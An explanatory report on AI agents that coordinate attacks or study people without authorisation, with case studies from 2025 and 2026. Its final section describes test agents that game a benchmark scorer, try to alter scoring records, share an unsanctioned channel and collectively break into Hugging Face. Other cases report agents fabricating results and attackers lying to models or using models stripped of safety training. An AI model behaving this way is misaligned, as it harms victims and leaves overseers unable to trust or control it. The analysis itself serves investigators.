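# AI systems that coordinate with one another to attack, or that study people without authorisation

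## What is claimed when AI systems are said to coordinate, attack or study people

AI systems that can take many steps without a person approving each one pose two linked risks. The first is coordinated attack, in which several such systems work together, or direct one another, to break into computers or to harm or deceive people. The second is unauthorised study, in which a system collects information about people, or works out their traits and likely behaviour, without permission from anyone entitled to give it.

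Claims about either risk tend to be made in a single sentence, such as "AI agents coordinated a cyberattack". That sentence combines four claims: that software carried out the acts, that several agents acted together, that they had a harmful goal, whatever its source, and that nobody with the right to permit the attack had done so. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

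### Agents, orchestrators and messages

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that on its own can only produce text in reply to text. An **AI agent** is a model "autonomously using tools in a loop", as Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) puts it. Software gives the model a written goal, and the model writes a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes its next request. According to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), a person may supply only a high-level goal in plain text, leaving the model to guide the planning.

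An agent's **developer** is the company that trained the model, and its **operator** is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it its task. The developer and operator may be the same. Either may keep a **transcript**, a record of the agent's reasoning, messages and actions. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, so a large number of agents does not necessarily mean a large number of different systems.

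An **orchestrator** is an agent that divides work and assigns it to other agents. In the system that Anthropic describes, a lead agent plans how to answer a user's question, then creates subordinate agents and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and the limits of its task. The subordinates search in parallel and report back, and the lead agent decides whether to assign more work. Companies build such systems because they perform better on some tasks. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a group of its mid-2025 models beat a single agent by 90.2%, though multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat.

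*InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in agent systems, lists four ways of arranging agents: hierarchical, centralised (one orchestrator over the rest), decentralised, and systems in which agents post to a shared pool of messages. In the centralised design of *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), subordinates report to the orchestrator and write to a common store that only the orchestrator reads. They never communicate directly with one another. *Orchestral AI* (2026) presents software for building agents in which one agent calls another in the same way that it would call a search tool, and the called agent cannot tell whether the caller was an agent or a human. A subordinate's transcript may therefore contain an order without showing whether a person gave it, so an investigator has to trace the order back through the agents above it.

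*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines an agent system as *S* = (*A*, *E*, *C*, Ω), where *A* is the set of agents, *E* the environment they share, *C* the communication topology (who can send information to whom) and Ω the policy for assigning and combining work. In an "independent" system, *C* contains only links from each agent to an aggregator that collects the results. The working agents have no links to one another, so messages between them cannot explain why two of them do the same thing.

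That inference holds only if the real *C* matches the one on the diagram, which it did not in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated used an unsanctioned message board during an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Coordination, collusion and mere similarity

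**Coordination** means that agents adjust what they do in response to what other agents say or do, whether or not anyone permits it. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of coordination than it may seem, because agents can duplicate each other's work without responding to each other. When Anthropic's lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", two subordinate agents both investigated 2025 supply chains while another investigated the 2021 car-industry chip crisis. Anthropic attributes this to vague instructions, which had not divided the work properly. An outsider who saw only the two matching sets of searches might have mistaken them for coordination.

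*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out in a footnote that two agents' decisions can be correlated because the agents communicated or because a common cause shaped both. Common causes are plentiful, since many agents run on a small number of similar models with overlapping training data. The sign of coordination to look for is therefore dependence, meaning that one agent would have changed course if the other had acted differently.

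One system's behaviour can depend on another's without any messages passing between them. In 2017, German petrol stations began widely adopting price-setting algorithms that used competitors' prices as an input. A study cited by Hammond and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude, although they infer this from prices. Economists call collusion *tacit* when the parties do not communicate and *explicit* when they do.

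An agent facing a near-copy of itself could cooperate solely because it concludes that the copy will make the same choice. This falls just outside the definition of coordination because neither agent reacts to anything the other has said or done, but the joint effect may be the same.

**Collusion** is coordination that the people responsible for the agents did not want. It need not be secret or injure a third party, though the everyday word suggests both. For example, agents collude if they openly swap answers in a test whose rules forbid it. If agents cooperate in a burglary as the burglar intended, they are coordinating but not colluding, however harmful the result.

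*What is an "AI swarm"*, from CBS News, describes a swarm as a group of AIs working together towards a shared goal. That goal could be running hospital admissions, so the word "swarm" alone does not mean that the systems are attacking people or studying them without authorisation. The article contrasts a swarm with a single bot that sends an unauthorised email after a sloppily worded instruction.

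### Who set the goal, and who divided the work

Here, an attack means an attempt to enter, damage or take over a computer system without its owner's permission, or to harm or deceive a person. Most claims about attacks by groups of agents can be sorted by whether a person or the agents set the harmful goal, and whether a person or the agents divided the work. The examples in the grid are invented.

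| | A person divided the work | The agents divided the work |
|---|---|---|
| **A person set the harmful goal** | A thief tells one agent to list a bank's staff, a second to write false invoices and a third to send them. | A thief tells one orchestrator to defraud the bank, and it creates and briefs forty agents. |
| **The agents set the harmful goal** | A manager gives three agents one warehouse each to count; each finds figures missing and breaks into the supplier's system to get its own share. | Agents on unrelated stock counts find one another's notes and share out a break-in at the supplier that no person requested. |

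Every case in the upper row is a **human-directed attack**, no matter how much of the work the agents did. The lower right-hand cell is a **self-organised attack**, which the agents started and divided among themselves without any person asking for it. Cases in the lower left-hand cell have no settled name, so a careful writer will describe them in full.

The first question is about the *harmful* goal. Every agent gets some task from an operator. In the lower row, the operator told the agents to count stock, and the agents adopted breaking in as a step towards doing so. A headline such as "the AI was told to do it", written because a person had started the agents, confuses the assigned task with the harmful goal.

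Saying that agents "set" a goal is also shorthand. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing goals to a system only where doing so helps predict its behaviour. On that reading, a case belongs in the lower row if no person's instruction contained the harmful aim and the agents' actions consistently served it. This doesn't imply malice or inner experience. Real cases may also fall between cells, for instance when a person sketches a rough division of labour and an orchestrator fills in the rest. It is then more useful to describe how much each contributed.

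### Three kinds of permission

**Authorisation** is permission for an act from someone entitled to give it. An act may need permission from up to three parties, and one party's permission does not replace another's.

The operator's permission covers what the agent may do during its task. The system owner's permission covers entry to a computer, account or database. The affected person's permission covers the use of information about that person. When a security firm sets agents to test a client's network at the client's request, the first two permissions are in place. If the agents then read employees' mail and rank the employees by how easily a trick would fool them, the third is missing unless the employees agreed to it. In other cases, the system owner's permission is missing. Suppose a patient asks an agent to fetch her own medical records, and the agent enters through a doctor's account.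 She is both the operator and the person concerned, and she has agreed to the use of her data, but the hospital has not agreed to the entry. The fact that a password works does not show that the system's owner has permitted the agent to use it.

Claims about studying people depend on the third permission. **Human modelling** means inferring a person's traits, predicting their behaviour or simulating their responses from information about them. **AI surveillance** is the systematic collection or analysis of information about people by an AI system, whoever ordered it. Either can be legitimate, and a person may ask for human modelling, for example when they want recommendations that suit their taste.

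Permission to collect individual pieces of information does not amount to permission to combine them. Hammond and colleagues describe inference attacks, in which several actors with limited access each gather something minor and the pieces together reveal something sensitive. A group of agents can do this without any of them exceeding its access. Hammond and colleagues add that privacy losses accumulate when several AI systems deal with the same people, so that information ends up being used for purposes those people never consented to. An assessor therefore has to consider the combined result as well as each act of collection.

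### The 2025 taxonomy of multi-agent risks

The fullest account of how groups of agents go wrong is a February 2025 report by Hammond and his co-authors, published through the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity. It describes three kinds of failure: *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; *conflict*, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and *collusion*, in which agents cooperate where people did not want them to. It also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, though the factors overlap and the list is not exhaustive. The last column below applies the factors to attacks.

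| Risk factor | Meaning | Bearing on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents hold information that others lack | Direct where an attack works by deception |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link alters the whole network | Direct: harmful instructions can spread between agents |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour certain dispositions | Indirect: they may reward deceit before any attack begins |
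| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapting to one another produce feedback loops | Indirect: a clash may escalate |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or can make credible threats | Mainly extortion |
| Emergent agency | A group shows abilities or goals that no member has alone | Direct |
| Multi-agent security | Many interacting agents create new means of attack and new targets | Direct |

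Of the three failure modes, only collusion fits a self-organised attack. A human-directed attack fits none of them well, because nothing has failed from its operator's point of view. The taxonomy covers such attacks under multi-agent security, where, according to the paper, the agents' own objectives may hardly matter. The paper cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) that combined a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with fewer. Each model alone produced vulnerable code in less than 3% of attempts, but together they did so in 43%. The models are now old, but the experiment shows why testing each model separately can miss what a combination will do.

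Emergent agency was the most speculative entry in the taxonomy. The example given was a termite colony, which builds a mound that no single termite could, and the authors knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the taxonomy, said that most of the dynamics it described had "not yet emerged". That is out of date, at least for collective abilities, because the agents on the 2026 message board reached milestones that, according to Wijk and colleagues, they could not have reached alone.

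### Why the two risks are joined

An attacker who knows a target well can choose a lie that the target will believe. Phishing, which means sending false messages to obtain passwords or money, has long worked better when the messages include a few true details, but collecting those details by hand takes time. Hammond and colleagues expect coordinated agents to save much of that time by combining surveillance tools with personalised messages and adjusting their tactics to each reply. They also suggest that a person may be easier to persuade through many small contacts with seemingly unconnected agents than through one, and that dividing the work among specialised agents makes the campaign harder to detect. These are forecasts, and the passage includes no measured case.

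In their own small experiment, a model's deceptive behaviour did change with what it was told about its target, although the target was a machine. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how language models can be manipulated, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. It tried to manipulate the score in about 4% of cases when told that another language model would do the scoring, and never when told that humans would. Because the training documents had described the weakness, the experiment did little to test whether a model would find such a weakness unaided.

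A successful break-in can also yield private information. An agent that acts for someone is a target because an attacker may be able to extract the information it holds about that person. A single case can therefore raise questions about both attack and unauthorised study, and evidence of an attack is a reason to ask what the attackers learned about people.

### The order of questions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has proposed questions for investigating incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the questions cover which models were involved, the conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, and whether agents deceived people or colluded. Root causes are a separate area of inquiry. Someone judging a public claim first needs to establish whether an attack or a study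 of people happened at all.

1. What happened, and to which system or person? Agents that discussed a break-in have not yet broken in.
2. Whose permission was missing: the operator's, the system owner's or the affected person's? If nobody's was, the claim fails here.
3. Which models were running, who operated them, and which safeguards were active?
4. Did the agents respond to one another, or did they only behave alike? Messages are good evidence, and so is a change of course that follows another agent's act.
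5. Who set the harmful goal? Follow the instructions upwards from the subordinate agents until they reach a person who asked for the harm, or until no such person appears.
6. Who divided the work? Together with the previous answer, this places the case in the grid.
7. If the agents did coordinate, had the people responsible for them wanted that? Only if they had not is the word "collusion" right.
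8. What did the agents collect or infer about people, and did they use it to deceive anyone?
9. Why did it happen? An explanation from the models' training, or from a failed safeguard, is worth testing once the earlier answers are firm enough to say what needs explaining.

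## Recognising an attack in which a person directs many AI agents

People who direct attacks by AI agents vary widely in how much they do after giving the first instruction. In one of the cases that companies published between November 2025 and November 2026, people approved each step deeper into a victim's network. In another, investigators recovered one instruction and nothing after it. Both attacks were human-directed, but there is often less evidence about the person's part than readers would expect from the headlines.

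### Roles and points of decision

The person names a target, or a type of target, and what they want from it, and an orchestrator divides the work among the agents. One agent surveys the target's computers and another looks for weaknesses, while others try to break in or sort the stolen files. After each stage, the orchestrator either starts the next or waits for the person. The orchestrator may go by another name, such as "planner agent" in Google's threat report of November 2026. There may also be no orchestrator, in which case the person assigns the work.

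Pauses for human approval are the most useful thing to look for in a transcript. An agent writes up its findings for a person, and the work stops until an approval arrives. This shows that a person knew what the agents had found and chose to continue. Without these pauses, an investigator has only the first instruction to go by, so its wording matters much more.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the earliest detailed account of such an attack. It describes a campaign that the company named GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it and banned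 accounts as it found them. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

People picked the targets. After that, according to Anthropic, they stepped in at three main points:

- before the agents went from surveying a target to breaking in;
- before the agents used stolen passwords to move further into a network;
- before any data left the victim, when a person decided what to take and keep.

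In one worked example in the report, the agents spent one to four hours finding a weakness, testing it and using it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the break-in. In another, the agents worked through a database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding which data to take.

The attackers lied to the model about the purpose of the work, and the subordinate agents saw only part of the work. Someone who read only one subordinate's transcript could therefore mistake the attack for a legitimate security test. The evidence of a harmful goal is with the orchestrator or the person directing it.

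It is less clear who orchestrated the attack. In one passage, Anthropic describes Claude as the system that split the attack into tasks for subordinate agents. In another, it describes Claude as carrying out specific technical actions on people's instructions, while "orchestration logic" kept track of the attack and moved it from phase to phase. Such logic can be an ordinary program. If the attackers wrote one, people divided up more of the work themselves than the report's title implies, and the case falls between the two upper cells of the grid.

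It is hard to tell from an attack's methods whether agents were involved. The GTG-1002 attackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools. Fidelis Security, a security company, makes a similar point about an intrusion that Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, investigated in September 2026. No single technique was new, but the intrusion stood out for how much happened at once, as several specialised agents worked on different parts of the victim's systems.

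### What "80 to 90 per cent" measures

The most often repeated claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic applies this figure to "tactical" work and says it is based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. The company puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent, but of "total effort" rather than tactical work.

It doesn't define a unit of work, which could be a request, an hour or a finished task. The same campaign can look almost wholly automatic or wholly under human control, depending on what one counts. In hours, people account for only about 3 to 5 per cent of the total, if the shorter human times in the two worked examples go with the shorter agent times and the longer with the longer. If one instead counts approvals at the points of decision, people made all of them.

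The attack's pace, with thousands of requests at its peak and several operations a second, is good evidence that nobody was typing each request. It can't show whether an agent or a program written by the attackers decided what to request next, so Anthropic goes too far in saying that the pace "proves" the use of an autonomous model.

A similar percentage appears in a case with a quite different structure. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a Russian-speaking criminal, working alone, who moved a live network of hijacked computers to a new control system in six minutes. The researchers had more than 200 logs of his sessions with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and put his own share of the work at 11 per cent. He said what he wanted in plain Russian, and the AI designed, wrote, installed and corrected the software. None of the work described required a group of agents. A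 high AI share is therefore not evidence that agents coordinated, and in both cases the harmful goal was still the person's.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Sceptics complained that Anthropic had published little that others could check, and they were largely right. The report names no victims and contains no extracts from transcripts. It includes no indicators of compromise (network addresses, file signatures and similar traces that would let other organisations search their own records for the same attackers). It also gives no grounds for attributing the campaign to a state-sponsored group.

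The closest thing to a reply is the report's statement that Anthropic notified the affected organisations as appropriate, coordinated with authorities and told industry partners. If it did, some outsiders could check parts of the account, although the public cannot see what they concluded.

The company could have said how many sessions it examined, what it counted as a unit of work and how many approvals it found without exposing a victim or a method. There are decent reasons to withhold other details, since victims may not want their names published and other attackers could learn from full transcripts.

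If the victims had disclosed more, they could have confirmed that someone got in, when, and what was taken, but not whether a person or an agent chose each step. The main evidence for that is the transcript held by Anthropic, which also sells the model and recommends in the same report that defenders adopt AI. The campaign's existence is therefore easier to believe than the claim that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, because several outside parties were in a position to contradict the former, while the latter depends on Anthropic's own account.

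One of its findings does run against the company's commercial interest. Anthropic reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, and the company says this remains an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

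### Who chose the targets

People chose the victims in GTG-1002. The first well-documented exception is a campaign that Unit 42 described in July 2026. The researchers could read the attacker's working files because the attacker's agent, in response to a command, had exposed them to the internet. The files included the log of a session on 7 May in which a single agent, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, looked for systems to attack.

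The agent began with one type of software and found 84 installations, only one of which ran a vulnerable version. When its attempts to break in failed, it rejected the product as too small a target and compared ten other families of software by how widely organisations used them and how serious their known flaws were. It chose a product with about 25,000 installations exposed in China, sampled around 100 of them, probed about 40 and found three that looked vulnerable. Its attacks on those three also failed. The log ends after the agent scanned more than 50 others without success.

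The agent chose its targets in the sense that it ranked the options and changed course with no recorded prompting. The claim that nobody guided it is less well supported. Unit 42 says it could not recover any operator input beyond the initial task, which does not rule out that there was some. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from UT Austin RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas, makes the stronger claim that the operator sent one instruction "and walked away", but no one outside the operation is known to have established that. The attacker had also given the agent a written procedure for finding exposed machines, so a person had shaped the search before it began.

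The agent's campaign compromised nobody, but the same attacker, working by hand, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. An article that describes the AI's choice of targets alongside those confirmed breaches will mislead readers unless it makes clear that the attacker carried out the breaches by hand.

Letting agents choose targets can also work against an attacker. *BOSSAI* (2026), by the security company Acronis, describes 12 agents that an operator in Taiwan aimed at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Because he had told the agents not to bother him, they narrowed this range of targets themselves, partly by mistake. They passed over possible targets that he might have wanted, including a Honduran military base, because they judged these to be outside their task.

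### Whether agents directed other agents

Some of BOSSAI's agents built and maintained the infrastructure, and others looked for weaknesses or attacked. They did not communicate with one another. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the attacker copied one agent's output and pasted it into another. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* likewise says that he aligned the agents' work himself. Acronis nevertheless calls BOSSAI a "mesh" and says that its agents were "working together".

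He was the orchestrator, a role that an agent fills in the usual design. One agent's output shaped what the next one did only because he chose what to pass on. If he had stopped, the agents would have carried on separately or not at all. This is the clearest example so far of the upper left-hand cell of the grid, where a person both sets the goal and divides the work. It also shows that a person can be barely involved while each agent works and still be indispensable between tasks.

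In an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, software may have directed the agents and adapted their work to results, which BOSSAI's design could not do without its operator. The Israeli security company Dream recovered an archive of 1,395 files, which it took to be the attackers' workspace. According to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, Dream found that as many as eight agents worked in parallel over four days, and that when one method failed, the system assigned another agent to research an alternative. The agents reportedly mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could not identify the model.

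There is little public evidence on whether CyberStrikeAI's agents respond to one another. NDTV reports that researchers at TrendAI found 44 agents, the most of any of these systems, covering every stage of an attack from surveying a target to writing the final report. During a short period in October 2026, the platform checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. Each organisation got a report in the same format with its own log of evidence. TrendAI reasonably inferred a structured, automated process from this, but a fixed sequence of steps, with each agent doing its part and none responding to another, would also produce identical formats. Testing whether the agents responded to one another requires evidence of messages or changes of course, and NDTV describes neither.

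| Case | Who set the harmful goal | Who chose the targets | Did agents direct agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | People | People | Yes, according to the company, though ordinary software may have done part of it |
| Session of 7 May 2026 (Unit 42) | A person | The agent, following an initial task | No, there was only one agent |
| BOSSAI (Acronis) | A person, or a small group | A person, with agents narrowing the list | No, a person relayed between them |
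| Attack on Taiwan's government, July 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | Unidentified attackers | Probably people | Yes, according to Dream |
| CyberStrikeAI (NDTV) | Unidentified operator | Not reported | Not shown |

The security company Straiker has also made a claim about 400 banks, but nobody has verified it, so it can't yet support a conclusion about any of these questions.

### Why a count of agents misleads

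People who count agents do not all count the same thing. The system in Unit 42's recovered session was one agent, made up of a model, DeepSeek, and the software running it, Hermes Agent. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes Hermes Agent as handling orchestration and DeepSeek as "a reasoning agent", and Unit 42 uses similar language. A reader could easily take these for two agents, one directing the other. Unit 42's list of the attacker's tools also makes counting harder, because it covers four AI tools and seven named models or model families, some of which the attacker had used only to test a connection.

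A count of agents may include some that are inactive. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reports that only nine of BOSSAI's 12 agents were active during the investigation. An "agent" in such a count may also be little more than a role, a set of written instructions given to a model that other agents share. A count of 44 could therefore refer to roles that a platform calls on one after another, which would amount to a long checklist, or to agents that divide targets among themselves, which would be something new.

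An attack that uses more agents doesn't necessarily do more damage. According to published figures, at most eight agents took thousands of records in Taiwan, while 44 agents checked 19 organisations for weaknesses and NDTV did not report any breaches. In Unit 42's case, the most effective attacker was a person working by hand.

Counts of targets need the same care, because a claim that agents "hit" hundreds of organisations may refer to attempted attacks or only successful ones. The Hacker News reports that BOSSAI's operator aimed at hundreds of organisations and that the agents collected data from or got into about ten. In Thailand, the agents selected 489 potential targets across 45 institutions and took data from three universities. Unit 42 counted attempts against more than 460 targets and confirmed 14 successes, all of them manual, although the attacker had deleted a file listing an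 unknown number of further hosts.

An agent's own report of success is unreliable. The errors in GTG-1002 recurred in BOSSAI, whose operator, after commercial models refused to attack, had switched to weaker ones with their safety training removed. At Taiwan's national disaster-response centre, one of the agents' tools reported a critical flaw that did not exist, according to The Hacker News. Radar Digital adds that some agents recorded failed attempts as successful attacks. An investigator who trusted these logs would overstate the harm, so investigators need to match each entry to the victim's records or the stolen data.

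Even careful human summaries can differ from the detailed accounts they summarise. Acronis says in its summary that breaches at universities and emergency services led to the theft of medical and personal data. But The Hacker News points out that in its detailed account of a Taipei fire department's patient platform, Acronis says only that the medical records were exposed, meaning that anyone could have read them without logging in. This does not establish whether the agents took them.

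### Who checked the vendors' claims

Nearly every finding here comes from a company that sells either AI or protection against attacks. Such companies gain from being the first to report something, and several have claimed firsts. Anthropic believed that it had documented the first large-scale cyberattack that ran largely without human intervention. According to Fidelis Security, the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026 what it assessed as the first complete ransomware operation run by a single autonomous agent. A month later Dream claimed the first end-to-end autonomous attack on a government. All three claims can be true, because each is qualified differently, but together they are poor evidence of a trend.

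The vendors' reports are worth considering despite their commercial interest, because the vendors have the data and several published results that weaken their own headlines. Unit 42 said plainly that the autonomous attacks had failed, when it could have dwelt on the attacker's confirmed breaches. Acronis describes the agents' mistakes and refusals at length. These admissions deserve more trust than the way the reports characterise the attacks.

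Outside parties have confirmed parts of three of the 2026 cases, but in each they confirmed less than the vendor claimed. For the July campaign, OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that OpenAI had disabled an account it believes is linked to the attacker before Unit 42 shared its findings. This supports the view that the attacker tried several companies' models, but it isn't evidence about the DeepSeek session, in which the agent chose its own targets.

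Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that AI-assisted attacks had struck government agencies in July. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* reports that the ministry found a mix of manual and agent-assisted work, whereas Dream had described an end-to-end autonomous attack. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders cannot easily determine which account is right. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted in the same article, noted that a person had still chosen whom to attack. According to SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, many other security professionals also did not go as far as calling the attack fully autonomous. It is safest to describe the attack as directed by humans, with agents doing much of the work, though how much is disputed.

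The BOSSAI case has the best check, because the police reached it by investigating an alleged fraud. Taiwanese investigators wanted to know how an undertaker accused of defrauding bereaved families had learned of the deaths. They matched records of abnormal connections to the fire services' dispatch systems with traces of network use, and searched eight addresses on 12 and 13 November 2026. The Investigation Bureau said that a system called BOSSAI had used several AI agents to attack the dispatch systems since April, according to *駭客AI入侵消防系統竊OHCA資訊 賣殯葬業者搶生意2人羈押獲准* from 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site. The bureau alleges that the hackers sold details of emergency calls, including cardiac arrests, to undertakers who wanted to reach families first. A court ordered two suspects detained and a third got bail, but nobody has been convicted.

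The police account supports the existence of the system, its use of several agents and the theft of dispatch data. Acronis was highly confident that a single person in the city of Hualien had done everything, but investigators identified three suspects. 聯合新聞網's *駭客入侵消防系統竊救護資訊 轉售殯葬業搶生意牟利* reports a preliminary finding that two were partners and the third belonged to another group.

The victims also match only in part. Prosecutors allege break-ins at the National Fire Agency and at the fire department of Taoyuan, a city near Taipei. Acronis documented dispatch records from Taipei. According to The Hacker News, it found no confirmed access to a national fire agency login portal that the agents had attacked. Acronis observed only 12 days of activity, so both accounts may be correct about different periods. Radar Digital rightly warns that the evidence does not link the three suspects to every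 attack that Acronis describes in other countries.

The undertaker had also bought a radio tuned to the Taoyuan fire department's channels and, investigators say, used it to listen to ambulance calls. Some of what he knew about the dead may therefore never have passed through an AI agent.

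## Recognising an attack that AI agents organise among themselves

In each attack described so far, a person wanted the victim harmed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing divided the work of breaking into Hugging Face among themselves, although nobody had asked them to break in. This is the main documented case of a self-organised attack. Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from the investigation by Wijk and colleagues and from two accounts that OpenAI published on the same day, 26 August.

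### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each task gives the agent a program and names a flaw in it. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI runs such tests with some safeguards switched off to find out the most a model can do. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

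In many tasks, the named flaw could not lead to the flag. The test's designers had not intended this, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be used. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead counts the tasks that none of the company's models had solved before the incident, which were 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

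From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but without its usual safeguards against hacking.

### From a request for help to an attack

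On 8 July, an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had found a shared channel that OpenAI had not approved, and at about 23:00 UTC it posted a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents found a way to work out the flag for any task without using the intended flaw in less than four hours. They could have submitted those flags for full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flags. But agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag through the shortcut.

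They therefore began several large projects to make cheating look legitimate. Some agents tried to substitute easier programs for the ones they had to attack. Others tried to interfere with the scoring or alter the records of what they had done. These projects accounted for most of the activity on the message board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack.

The attack grew out of this work, as agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. By the afternoon, when another agent managed to run commands on those servers, roughly 60 per cent of the board's messages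 and files concerned the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it could say that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July.

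Headlines often repeat the figure of 700 attackers, which includes every agent that did something clearly useful to the attack, even those that only searched for credentials. The board held about 1.2 million entries, but counting each one as a message would overstate the traffic about seventeenfold, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

### How the agents organised themselves

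One agent became the orchestrator without anyone appointing it. About ten hours after the board began, a second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 introduced itself. The second agent had a much larger budget left, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The second agent wrote that it should build a way to delegate, "not own everything", and went on to send hundreds of assignments.

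Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to a fifth on 9 July and fell to about a twentieth by 11 July, when other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced to the successor.

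It did not lead the attack on Hugging Face, though it sent some assignments for it. It was looking for a connection between the company's systems and the programs in the test, and it seems to have stopped pursuing this when the agents it sent found none. Other agents coordinated the attack and assigned the remaining agents to different parts of it. In the BOSSAI case, one man had carried every result from agent to agent, but an investigator of this attack would find several orchestrators, each of which directed some of the agents some of the time.

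The agents also developed shared rules. An agent could "own" a resource, ask others to "HOLD" or "STOP", or "VETO" a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent that owned it did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked up how the group had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no agent vetoed the plan. The owner later thanked it.

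The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Others overwrote shared work or ignored requests to pause. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. Nineteen agents signed 429 messages, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

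An investigator can separate coordination from coincidence by looking for evidence that one agent responded to another. The first two agents to create personal mailboxes on the board seem to have had the idea independently, since both faced the same clutter. A later agent, however, inspected an existing mailbox, wrote that it would use the new convention and created its own.

Some agents also put their own tasks at risk for the group. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and could no longer act, so an agent that ran an experiment to help the others learn about scoring could not benefit from the result. The successor told some long-running agents to act as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run these experiments.

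Agents could put considerable pressure on one another to take part. One agent had promised to join an experiment that would probably make it fail its task, then tried to delay. Another agent told it that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result "saves hundreds". The reluctant agent decided in its reasoning to keep its promise, but the investigators did not confirm that it did. In another experiment, an agent agreed to try something that might crash it and promised to report back. Its transcript stops immediately afterwards, and the other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test.

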